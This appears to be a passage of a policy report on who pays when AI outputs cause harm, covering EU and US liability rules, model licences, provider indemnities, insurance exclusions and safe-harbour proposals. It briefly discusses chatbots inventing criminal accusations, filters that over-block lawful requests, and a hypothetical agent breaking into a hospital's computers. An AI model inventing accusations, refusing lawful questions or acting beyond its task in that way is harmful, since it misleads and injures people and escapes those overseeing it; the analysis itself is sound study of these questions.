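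The directive does not count information or "mere source code" as a product, according to the text reproduced by Lexaris. A developer might also argue in its defence that a file of weights is closer to source code than to a working product, since it does nothing until somebody runs it. No court has had the chance to rule on this, because the directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

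The exemption suits a university laboratory much better than Google or Meta, which have commercial reasons to release weights. That seems fair to injured people, because the large companies can afford to pay. But the exemption therefore does least to encourage releases by the companies with the money to train the best models.

If the man had used a pharmacy's app built on the same weights, he could have sued the pharmacy whether or not the start-up was exempt. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for personal injury, though not for money the agent loses. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over reviving separate rules on AI liability.

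### Suppliers of medical implants

If a solvent company sells the finished product, claimants usually have someone besides the developer to sue. If the seller is bankrupt, or an anonymous user ran the model at home, the developer may be the only party they can sue. American suppliers of materials for medical implants were in a similar position in the 1990s, and Galasso and Luo studied how they responded.

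A company called Vitek made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of a DuPont polymer. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont in 651 lawsuits with 1,605 plaintiffs. DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from the material, won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

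Other suppliers saw the risk of selling to implant makers, especially as lawsuits over silicone breast implants were spreading at the same time. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded an indemnity and proof that the buyer could honour it.

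Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because those devices' failures might have discouraged work on them. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies' patents fell further than those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials was an important cause. Patents for the polymers did not fall, because implants provided only a tiny share of the suppliers' revenue.

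In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability of biomaterials suppliers* (2023), suppliers are now liable only if they made or sold the implant, or if their material failed to meet the agreed specifications. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years. Galasso and Luo treat this as suggestive evidence that the Act helped, since implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering better indemnities.

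The study supports the premise that claimants will pursue a rich supplier when the manufacturer cannot pay, and shows that a supplier can lose a great deal of money without losing a case. A developer that releases free weights earns little or nothing directly from each app built on them, much as the supplier earned little from five cents' worth of polymer, so even a successful defence could cost more than the release was worth. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same problem could arise.

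DuPont, however, could stop selling to implant makers and keep selling to car makers. A developer cannot publicly release weights for translators while keeping them from people who build companion apps, so fear of one use could lead it to withhold its next model from everyone. A hosted provider that refuses to serve companion apps is more like DuPont. But implant makers ran out of polymer, whereas already public weights stay in use after the developer stops releasing new ones.

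The case for shielding the supplier is also weaker for AI. DuPont sold an ordinary industrial material that Vitek decided to put into people's jaws. A developer trains a chatbot to answer people's questions and shapes how it answers, so a dangerous answer looks much more like a defect in what the developer supplied.

The fall in patents also did not necessarily leave patients worse off. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but that figure does not fully count the benefit of fewer failed implants. In a later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, they found that lawsuits reduced the number of new devices in the affected categories but appear to have led companies to develop safer ones.

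### A formal model of openness rules

Whether liability stops a developer from releasing a model's weights also depends on what the developer gains by releasing them. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses the release decision as a game. It covers rules that reward openness, such as the exemptions in the EU's AI Act, but not lawsuits. Exempting open developers from liability would work in much the same way, because only closed developers would bear the cost.

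The players are a developer with a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. A regulator first sets a threshold of openness, θ, and a penalty, p, for developers that fall short of it. The two companies then agree on δ, the developer's share of the revenue from paid access. Next the developer chooses how open to make the model, from ω = 0 (closed) to ω = 1 (fully open). Finally the specialist improves the model's performance from α₀ to α₁, which is cheaper to do when the model is more open. Total revenue equals the final performance, and the developer's payoff is

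(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p,

where it pays p only if ω is below θ. The first part is income, which includes a reputational benefit, ε, from being open. The next two parts are the cost of preparing a release and the cost of hosting.

Some invented figures show how a penalty can help both companies. Let α₀ be 0.1, ε 0.1, c 0.05 and θ 0.6.

| | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
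|---|---|---|
| Closed, equal shares (δ = 0.5), no penalty | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| Open to 0.6, developer keeps all paid-access revenue (δ = 1) | 0.059 | 0.106 |
| Closed, developer keeps all paid-access revenue (δ = 1), no penalty | 0.095 | 0 |

Both companies do better in the second row than in the first. But they cannot reach that outcome on their own, because once the specialist has agreed to δ = 1, the developer would close the model and take 0.095. A penalty above about 0.036 makes closing the model unprofitable, so the specialist can safely agree.

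Qiu and colleagues find that this works only when the original model is weak. With a stronger model, the rule can still lead the developer to make the model more open, but the specialist gains at the developer's expense. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer does not release the model at all.

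In the game-theoretic model, developers generally prefer to stay closed as performance rises, even without regulation, because a strong AI model sells well without a specialist's help. Companies therefore have a good commercial reason to keep their best models closed, so doing so is poor evidence that they fear lawsuits. Liability for open releases would make them more expensive, so it should matter most for models that a developer was only slightly inclined to release. The game leaves out competing developers and people harmed by outputs, so it cannot show how much openness is best for society.

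Developers' behaviour does not suggest that liability has had a large effect so far. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 while GEMA's lawsuit against it was pending, and Google kept Gemma's weights available after Blackburn's complaint.

### What closure would cost

Without open weights, researchers would lose the most direct way to study models. Some work on how models reach their answers requires access to the weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, let outsiders do safety research on a system close to the best of its time. A hosted provider can give researchers special access but can also withdraw it.

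Closing model weights would also reduce competition, because small companies could no longer build on a strong model without a large developer's permission. And users would lose local control. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patients' records in the building, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it themselves.

If liability led only American or European developers to stop releasing model weights, users could still turn to open models from Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Z.AI, much as foreign implant makers could turn to foreign suppliers. An injured person in Ohio might then have to sue a company in Beijing, and could find it hard to collect damages. American researchers and start-ups would depend on foreign developers, and victims might be no better off.

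In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025), a former in-house lawyer at the open-model developer Ai2, sees little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones. He argues that openness does not excuse copyright infringement or breaches of privacy, and would make an exception only for genuine non-commercial research.

Atkinson has a point about victims. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude gets nothing from the research that the same model made possible, and she may never learn who made the picture. Her claim against the developer is strongest if the developer skipped an affordable precaution before release, such as removing sexual images from the training data. It is much weaker if the developer took such precautions and somebody then worked to undo them. A negligence rule based on what the developer did while it still controlled the model could separate those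 two cases. Strict liability for every later output would treat them alike and give even careful developers a reason to stop releasing weights.

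## Model licences, indemnities and insurance

A developer can also use private agreements to decide who pays for harm, without changing its model. It can disclaim responsibility in the licence for its weights, or give paying customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their legal losses. Its customers can also buy insurance. These agreements affect how products work, because whoever takes on the loss usually asks for precautions in return.

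### What model licences allow

Apache 2.0 and MIT are *permissive* licences, first used for ordinary software. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), such as the one Stability AI used to release Stable Diffusion, add a list of forbidden uses. A *community licence* is one that a company writes itself, such as Meta's for Llama 4.

| | Permissive (Apache 2.0, MIT) | RAIL (Stable Diffusion) | Community licence (Llama 4) |
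|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Anyone | Anyone | Most people and companies outside the EU; those with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| For what | Anything | Anything except listed uses, such as exploitation, discrimination and medical advice | Anything except uses that Meta's policy forbids, such as deception |
| If the user breaks the use rules | There are none | The developer may restrict use | The licence ends |
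| Who bears the loss | The user | The user | The user, who must also cover claims against Meta over that use |

All of these licences disclaim the developer's liability, so a developer doesn't need use restrictions to do that. Restrictions might help it argue that a harmful use was unauthorised, although German prosecutors could use them against the publisher.

### Why a disclaimer does not bind a stranger

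Suppose a start-up builds a tenant-screening service on an open-weight model, which falsely reports that a nurse looking for a flat was once evicted. The model's licence disclaims all liability, but it does not bind the nurse because she never agreed to it. She can sue the start-up, and she can also sue the developer if defamation or negligence law gives her a claim. The disclaimer affects only the start-up, which will find it hard to recover from the developer whatever it pays her.

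Under Meta's licence, the start-up would also have to reimburse Meta if the nurse sued Meta, but Meta could recover no more than the start-up's assets are worth. The EU's new Product Liability Directive stops companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive.

Contracts for hosted access divide losses in a similar way. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit most claims between Anthropic and a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the start-up had paid Anthropic $20,000 in that period and the nurse won $300,000, the start-up could recover at most $20,000 from Anthropic. It would probably recover nothing, because Anthropic provides outputs "as is". The terms also require customers to warn their users that factual statements in outputs may be false.

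Deployers have already had to pay for false answers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable because its chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after buying his ticket. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### Do use restrictions reach users?

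A ban on harmful uses protects the public only if it reaches the people who run the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a *model card*, a page that describes the model, and 85% named a licence. But only 21.2% referred to a use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and neither their cards nor their licences mention the use policy Alibaba has for them.

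These figures measure how often developers give notice of a restriction, not how often users obey it. A restriction in a licence may also be hard to enforce. Software licences rely on copyright, so anyone who copies a program without following the licence infringes, whether or not they agreed to its terms. But copyright requires a human author, and Chae and colleagues doubt that a model's weights qualify. No court has settled the point.

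Without copyright in the weights, a developer would have to rely on contract law to enforce a licence. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, and somebody who gets the weights from a third party may never have agreed to the terms. If the Munich court was right about memorised lyrics, a model could contain songwriters' copyright works although its developer holds no copyright in the model.

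Use restrictions also conflict with the accepted meaning of open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not let a licence discriminate against any field of endeavour, so a licence that forbids military use is not open source. Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that, according to Chae and colleagues, it leaves no legal room for a separate use policy. Alibaba may therefore be unable to enforce its use policy against people who downloaded Qwen under Apache 2.0.

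Non-commercial developers in Europe, such as universities, might have to choose between forbidding dangerous uses of their models and keeping the Product Liability Directive's exemption for free software.

Chae and colleagues propose adapting the Apache 2.0 licence for models and attaching a use policy. They accept that developers would still struggle to detect violations, and suggest that sites such as Hugging Face remove models that people repeatedly misuse. That seems more practical than suing anonymous users, but it would not affect copies already downloaded.

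### What providers promise, and on what conditions

Companies that sell hosted access to models often indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims. Microsoft (2024) promises to defend customers over the output of its Copilot assistants and the OpenAI models it hosts, and to pay any judgment or settlement, as long as they used its filters. Customers must also not try to generate infringing material (InfoQ, 2023).

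The conditions are most detailed for businesses that build their own products on the OpenAI models. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires them to include an instruction "directing the model to prevent copyright infringement in its output". They must also test the product for copied material, deal with any significant copying that continues, and keep a report to show Microsoft if they make a claim. Open-ended writing tools need a filter that blocks protected text and another that blocks attempts to get around the safeguards. For code generators, businesses may flag matching code and comply with its licence instead of blocking it.

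OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, deny the indemnity to customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". Anthropic's indemnity excludes uses that the customer "knows or reasonably should know violates or infringes the rights of others". The April 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Generative AI Indemnified Services* covers generally available versions of Google's own hosted models, such as Gemini, but does not list the open-weight Gemma. The table includes further limits from an undated copy of Google's clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

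| Provider | What the customer must do | Examples of what the indemnity leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Keep filters on, instruct the model, test for copying, keep the report | Text that a delayed filter later flags as protected |
| OpenAI | Use the citation, filtering and safety features | Beta services, modified output, trade mark claims |
| Anthropic | Pay for the service and follow the usage policy | Claims that arise from the customer's changes or inputs, trade mark claims |
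| Google | Pay for a listed service | Output used after a rights holder complains, trade mark claims |

Small differences in wording could greatly change what an indemnity covers. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the customer modified the output. Read literally, that would exclude almost any text an editor had changed, even if the copied sentence came unchanged from the model. Anthropic's exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's change.

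Exclusions are also hard to predict when they depend on what a customer knew or had rights to. Michael Cherry, an analyst quoted by InfoQ, warned that people often will not realise they lack the right to use some content, especially where fair use is in doubt. Cohen's proposed payment rule would avoid disputes over customers' knowledge and rights because it depends on the training data instead.

These terms are good evidence that liability leads to filters, because the provider openly offers to pay for copying claims if the customer keeps the filter on. Microsoft's testing condition also counters the incentive to avoid finding problems, although a claimant might later demand the test report as evidence. But a magazine that turns off the text filter because it blocks lawful quotations risks losing its indemnity.

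The indemnities do not cover defamation or injury, so Air Canada would have had to pay for its chatbot's mistake under any of them. Providers probably find copyright risk easier to take on because they already defend their models against copyright claims, whereas the harm from a false answer depends heavily on how the customer uses it. Anthropic's terms also require the customer to defend Anthropic against claims that arise when the customer or its users break the usage policy, which gives a deployer a reason to screen its users.

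### Two firms, one indemnity

Suppose two small firms sell marketing copy that a model writes. Firm A uses a hosted model with an indemnity, and Firm B runs open weights on its own servers under an Apache licence. Each has a 2% chance a year of facing a copyright claim that would cost $500,000, and Firm A's provider would pay for four out of five such claims.

| Per year (invented figures) | Firm A (hosted) | Firm B (open weights) |
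|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the model | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| Expected loss from copyright claims | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $32,000 | $28,000 |

Firm B pays $4,000 less on average. If its assets are only $200,000, its expected loss falls from $10,000 to $4,000, and the copyright owner bears the remaining $6,000.

But a large client may refuse to buy from a supplier that could not survive a claim. Firm A can point to its provider's promise, although it protects A and not the client. Firm B has nothing similar to offer. If enough clients ask, B will move to a hosted model even though nobody has sued it or the developer of its weights. B would then have to send its clients' data to another company and could no longer adjust the model freely.

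In this way, liability could favour hosted access even if it deters no developer from releasing weights. The effect does not seem overwhelming so far, given how often people download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but download counts do not measure how many businesses build products on it.

### The 2026 insurance exclusions

Firm B could instead claim on its insurance. Many American businesses have *commercial general liability* policies, which cover bodily injury, property damage and some other wrongs, including defamation and copyright infringement in advertising. Older policies do not mention AI, so they may cover harm from it by default. Insurers call this *silent* coverage.

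In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what they remove:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation.
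- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, excludes any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained system that can create content, including text, images, audio, video or code. Suppose a restaurant has a chatbot draft its newsletter, and the draft falsely accuses a rival of poisoning customers. An ordinary policy might cover the rival's claim, but one with this exclusion probably would not. The wording has no exception for text that a person checked or edited.

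The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. The exclusion applies to any use of AI, and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content was generated by AI.

American regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Insurers do not necessarily use the forms once they are approved. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, the Insurance Services Office's parent company, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted the exclusions he helped write. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, expected rapid adoption but said that broad exclusions could drive customers to competitors.

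Lam defends the exclusions as a way to keep ordinary insurance available. He argues that an underwriter who cannot exclude an unfamiliar risk might refuse to insure the business at all. This is reasonable for a bakery that hardly uses AI, but it is little help to Firm B.

### What specialist insurers ask for

There is a small market for AI-specific insurance. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, offers cover of up to $50 million, and its rival Armilla offers up to $25 million. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares 55 AI risks with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It lists nine products described as covering intellectual property infringement and eight described as covering false outputs. The paper treats these counts as an upper limit on what the policies really cover, because they are based largely on insurers' public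 descriptions.

AIUC ties its policy to an audit. Trout and colleagues say a careful underwriter should ask any applicant whether the system deals with the public, how closely people oversee it, what filters it has, where its training data came from, and what its test and incident logs contain. They also recommend regular *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, and lower premiums for companies with better safeguards. Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which gains if businesses accept they need this kind of policy.

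### Can insurers price the risk?

Trout and colleagues concede that data on losses is scarce and that public records of AI incidents rarely give a cost in dollars. They suggest estimating the cost of a claim from similar claims that do not involve AI, since a chatbot that copies a protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. They would estimate how often failures occur from tests of the applicant's own system rather than from historical averages, because the technology changes quickly.

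The pricing formula multiplies the cost of an incident, its probability and the amount of use. It then adjusts the result for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many claims at once and divides it by one minus the insurer's profit margin.

Suppose tests show that a chatbot invents a criminal accusation once in 10,000 answers, and it gives 5 million answers a year, 500 of them with false accusations. If one in 10,000 of those accusations leads to a claim, and a claim costs $200,000, the expected annual loss is $10,000. With a margin of 20% of the premium and no other adjustments, the premium is $12,500. If one in 1,000 leads to a claim, the premium is $125,000. An insurer can use tests to estimate how often the chatbot invents accusations, but it can learn how often the people accused find out and sue only from experience with claims.

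Insurers also depend on most policyholders not having losses at the same time. Three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use through programming interfaces, so a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this combined risk.

For now, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations. A deployer with such a policy might have no cover for the false statements it was most worried about. Trout and colleagues admit that, without good logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the deployer's own set-up caused a loss, so the exclusion could also lead to disputes over claims.

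### Private regulators or absent ones

Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for its losses, which economists call *moral hazard*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can, for example, inspect the company, charge it more for poor safeguards, make it pay part of each loss, or refuse to insure it.

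American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. The laboratory wrote safety standards and tested products against them, and legal codes later relied on its certificates. Nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

Trout also reports critics' examples of insurers underpricing risks to win customers, failing to coordinate, or encouraging policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. Insurers would not correct over-blocking either, since they have the same reason as a liable developer to prefer stricter filters.

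Trout thinks insurers can contribute most on catastrophes that injure outsiders. He expects them to contribute much less on small risks and on accidents that hurt a product's own customers, because market pressure already encourages some care there. Most claims over false statements and copied lyrics are far smaller than the catastrophes he has in mind. He also thinks the specialised insurer he favours for the major AI developers is unlikely to appear unless the law requires it.

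The main evidence that insurers are simply withdrawing is the new exclusions. Trout and colleagues, who generally favour insurance as a form of regulation, call exclusions "a market exit, with no clear path to re-entry". An executive at the reinsurer Munich Re predicts that companies will want to buy back the cover they lose, which would help the specialists grow. But Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest businesses will need cover 10 to 100 times greater than specialists now sell. The fire insurers of 1894 had good reason to pay for safety tests because they would have to pay for the fires, whereas an insurer that has excluded generative AI has no comparable reason to examine a customer's chatbot.

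## Safe harbours and other ways to draft the rule

Where insurers withdraw, a developer's incentives depend mainly on the liability rule. Legislators and judges could write that rule in at least seven ways, and each would reward a different design.

| Rule | Design it would reward |
|---|---|
| Broad immunity | Whatever users will pay for, with few safeguards for outsiders |
| Strict liability | Strict filters, fewer risky subjects, hosted access |
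| Negligence with an objective standard | Precautions that a court would think worth their cost, with records to prove them |
| Safe harbour for approved practices | Whatever the approved list contains |
| Duty to correct after notice | Fast complaint handling, blocks on particular names or works |
| Liability for deployers only | Cautious apps built on largely unchanged models |
| Compulsory insurance | Safeguards that an insurer can easily check |

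### Immunity, strict liability and negligence

The case for broad immunity rests on a comparison with older technologies. Ball (2025), a policy researcher, notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that American telephone and electricity companies have near-total protection from claims over what their customers do with the service. If somebody commits fraud by telephone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball thinks AI will become just as basic to the economy, and that no company could pay for everything people do with it.

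But a phone company does not compose its customers' calls. When Google's AI Overviews made up a subscription scam, the people searching had not misused the tool, and immunity would have left the Munich publishers with nobody to sue. Ball avoids this objection by defending immunity only for harm that results from misuse. That is much more reasonable, but it would not protect the defendants in most defamation cases so far.

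At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes holding developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable when those systems cause catastrophic harm. It argues that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about design and training. The record companies' long effort to find out what Suno had trained on supports this. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

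The main drawback of strict liability is that it encourages over-blocking. The institute can reply that its proposal covers only catastrophes, and that preventing one would justify blocking a great many harmless chemistry questions. That argument would not justify strict liability for a false sentence in a biography.

A negligence rule with an objective standard removes most of the incentive to avoid testing, and it limits over-blocking if courts consider the lawful answers that a stricter filter would block. Claimants would still struggle to get evidence, but legislators can help them without removing the need to prove fault.

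The European Commission tried to do this with the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, a court could sometimes have presumed that the breach led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. People defamed by chatbots probably lost little from the withdrawal, since a general-purpose chatbot would not usually have counted as high-risk.

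### A safe harbour for standard practice

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley's proposal for AI defamation would base liability on whether a company followed standard practices for reducing falsehoods, instead of on what it knew. A developer that followed them would be protected from the claim even if its model still produced a false accusation. Engineers would have a clear target, and a test report would become evidence for the company instead of against it.

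The difficulty is deciding which practices to require. If the rule requires a filter but sets no limit on wrongful blocks, it will reward over-blocking just as strict liability does. The list of required practices will also go out of date. A rule that named Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers could have kept companies from switching to the next version, which needed much less compute.

Legislators could instead set targets for results. A developer might qualify for the safe harbour if its model stayed within set limits in an agreed test, both for inventing accusations and for refusing lawful questions about real people. Companies would train their models to pass, so the testers would have to keep the questions secret and replace them often. Testing seems manageable for accusations and copied lyrics, but harder for conversations about self-harm, where people disagree about what a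 good answer is.

### Ball's private certifiers

Ball would let private bodies write the standards because he thinks courts would write them badly. He accepts that ordinary liability law works reasonably well for harm from particular uses of AI, and that judges can adapt it to new harms. But he objects to letting it govern *frontier* development, the building of the most capable models.

Judges and jurors without technical expertise would write the first standards, based on the peculiar facts of the cases that reached them. Few cases would, since most claims are dismissed or settled. Ball adds that juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms, and that only about half the money paid in such litigation reaches victims. In the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries, about 85% does.

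He also argues that claimants will sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus and injured somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed.

The settlement in Garcia's case supports Ball's point that litigation produces few precedents. His argument about foreseeability is weaker. Negligence covers harm that a company could reasonably have foreseen, and Ball thinks almost anything is foreseeable from a machine that can do whatever human intelligence can. But a knife manufacturer can foresee stabbings and is not normally liable for them. Courts also ask whether the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution.

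Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private standards bodies. A developer could choose one, meet its safety and security standards and pass an audit each year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort (the law of wrongful injury) over other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the standards body withdrew its certification.

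Ball argues that the threat of losing protection would deter developers from choosing the most lenient body. If the commission revoked a negligent body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose its protection, so a careful company would avoid a body that also certified careless ones.

The threat of revoking a certifier's licence would work only if developers believed the commission would carry it out. If one body had certified the three largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong, so a commission might well hesitate. Ball himself calls the power "a blunt instrument". He also offers a milder version, in which a certificate would create a presumption of reasonable care that a claimant could disprove. This seems to protect better against lenient certifiers, because a claimant could show the court how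 little the certificate had required, but Ball warns that this version might attract fewer developers.

Either version would affect only some claims over outputs. Starbuck does not say that anybody misused Google's tools, and the music publishers are suing Anthropic under a copyright statute, so Ball's protection would not cover their claims. In a case like the Raines', the two sides would probably argue over whether a suicidal teenager's conversations counted as misuse.

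### Correcting an answer that the model writes afresh

A duty to correct errors after notice puts a light burden on companies and directs their effort to errors that somebody cares about. Copyright takedowns work this way, but a takedown notice identifies a file at a particular address, and a chatbot's false statement doesn't have one. Even if the company deletes the conversation, the model may repeat the accusation in different words. A company under pressure to guarantee that the model won't do so may block the person's name altogether, as OpenAI did with Brian Hood.

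A law could instead define a correction by its results. Suppose a teacher complains that a chatbot falsely says she has a criminal record. After the fix, the company asks the chatbot about her in 500 varied ways. If none of the answers repeats the claim, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of answers to similar questions would. The law could require the company to repeat the test for each new model and to check that the chatbot still answers ordinary questions about her.

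This would leave the first victim of each falsehood without a remedy, and many people never learn what a chatbot has written about them. People could also complain about true statements, as some do with takedown requests. Requiring evidence would discourage such complaints, but someone falsely accused of a crime may find it hard to prove that nothing happened.

### Deployers and compulsory insurance

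There is a good case for making only the deployer liable, because it chooses what the model is used for and the victim can usually find it, as Air Canada's customer could. But the Future of Life Institute objects that small firms can do little to test or repair a model they rent, and that developers already use contracts to pass liability on to them. Defenders can reply that deployers would buy from whichever developer offered the best indemnity, so the cost would return to the company able to fix the model. That might work for a bank, but a five-person start-up has to accept the standard terms, and the main providers' indemnities don't cover defamation.

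Compulsory insurance addresses a different problem, the defendant that cannot pay. It would ensure that successful claimants received some money, and it would give insurers a reason to inspect even companies with few assets. But insurers may refuse to sell the cover, in which case the requirement would amount to a ban. Ball recalls that uncertainty over liability in the 1980s left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. Insurers' new exclusions for generative AI make the same outcome plausible for AI companies.

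One reply is to limit how much insurance each company must buy. American nuclear operators buy a fixed amount of private insurance and share larger losses through an industry pool. AI developers could do the same, though a pool would make careful companies pay for careless ones.

### The American proposals

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But existing law may not settle whether the developer or the user should pay (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Members of Congress have proposed several answers, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

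| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Rule on open weights | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational harm, serious distress | No exemption | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | None reported | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
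| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | None reported | Draft, October 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Failure to guard against catastrophic risks | None reported | Under negotiation, September 2026 |

The *AI LEAD Act* (Durbin and Hawley, 2025), by a Democratic and a Republican senator, is the only one of the four that clearly covers false statements and harmful advice. It treats AI systems as products and counts the choice of training data as part of their design. A claimant could therefore argue that an image model was defective because its developer trained it on pornography.

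Under the bill, claimants could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The last claim is strict liability, which applies even if the developer took all possible care. A claimant alleging a defective design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative existed, but the bill attaches that requirement to the claim for careless design. If judges read it literally, claimants would have good reason to choose strict liability instead. The bill also offers no safe harbour. A court may consider a developer's compliance with safety regulations but can still find the product defective.

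Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. They would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, a court would dismiss them from the case once a solvent developer was a party to it. The bill would cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could threaten the disclaimers in open-weight licences and the liability caps in contracts for hosted access.

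The sponsors' summary, Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, mentions no exemption for small or non-profit developers. It says foreign developers would have to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, and the Act would apply to new suits even if the harm occurred before enactment. A developer could therefore face strict liability for weights it released years earlier and cannot recall. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as "Introduced" in late August 2026.

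The Senate duty-of-care draft would do much less for people harmed by ordinary outputs. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating it. The draft would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions.

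Nobody had published the draft's text by mid-September. The power to block releases would matter most for open weights, since the government could not undo a release. The draft would also override state AI laws. American defamation and negligence claims rest mostly on state law, so if the final wording overrode those claims too, it could affect liability for outputs more than the new duty would.

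### Liability for what an agent does

An agent is a model that carries out tasks, such as sending email or running code. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the harm doesn't depend on anybody believing what it wrote, so free-speech arguments and Section 230 offer its developer much less help. But the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which leaves a gap in criminal law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by Stanciuc, warned that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

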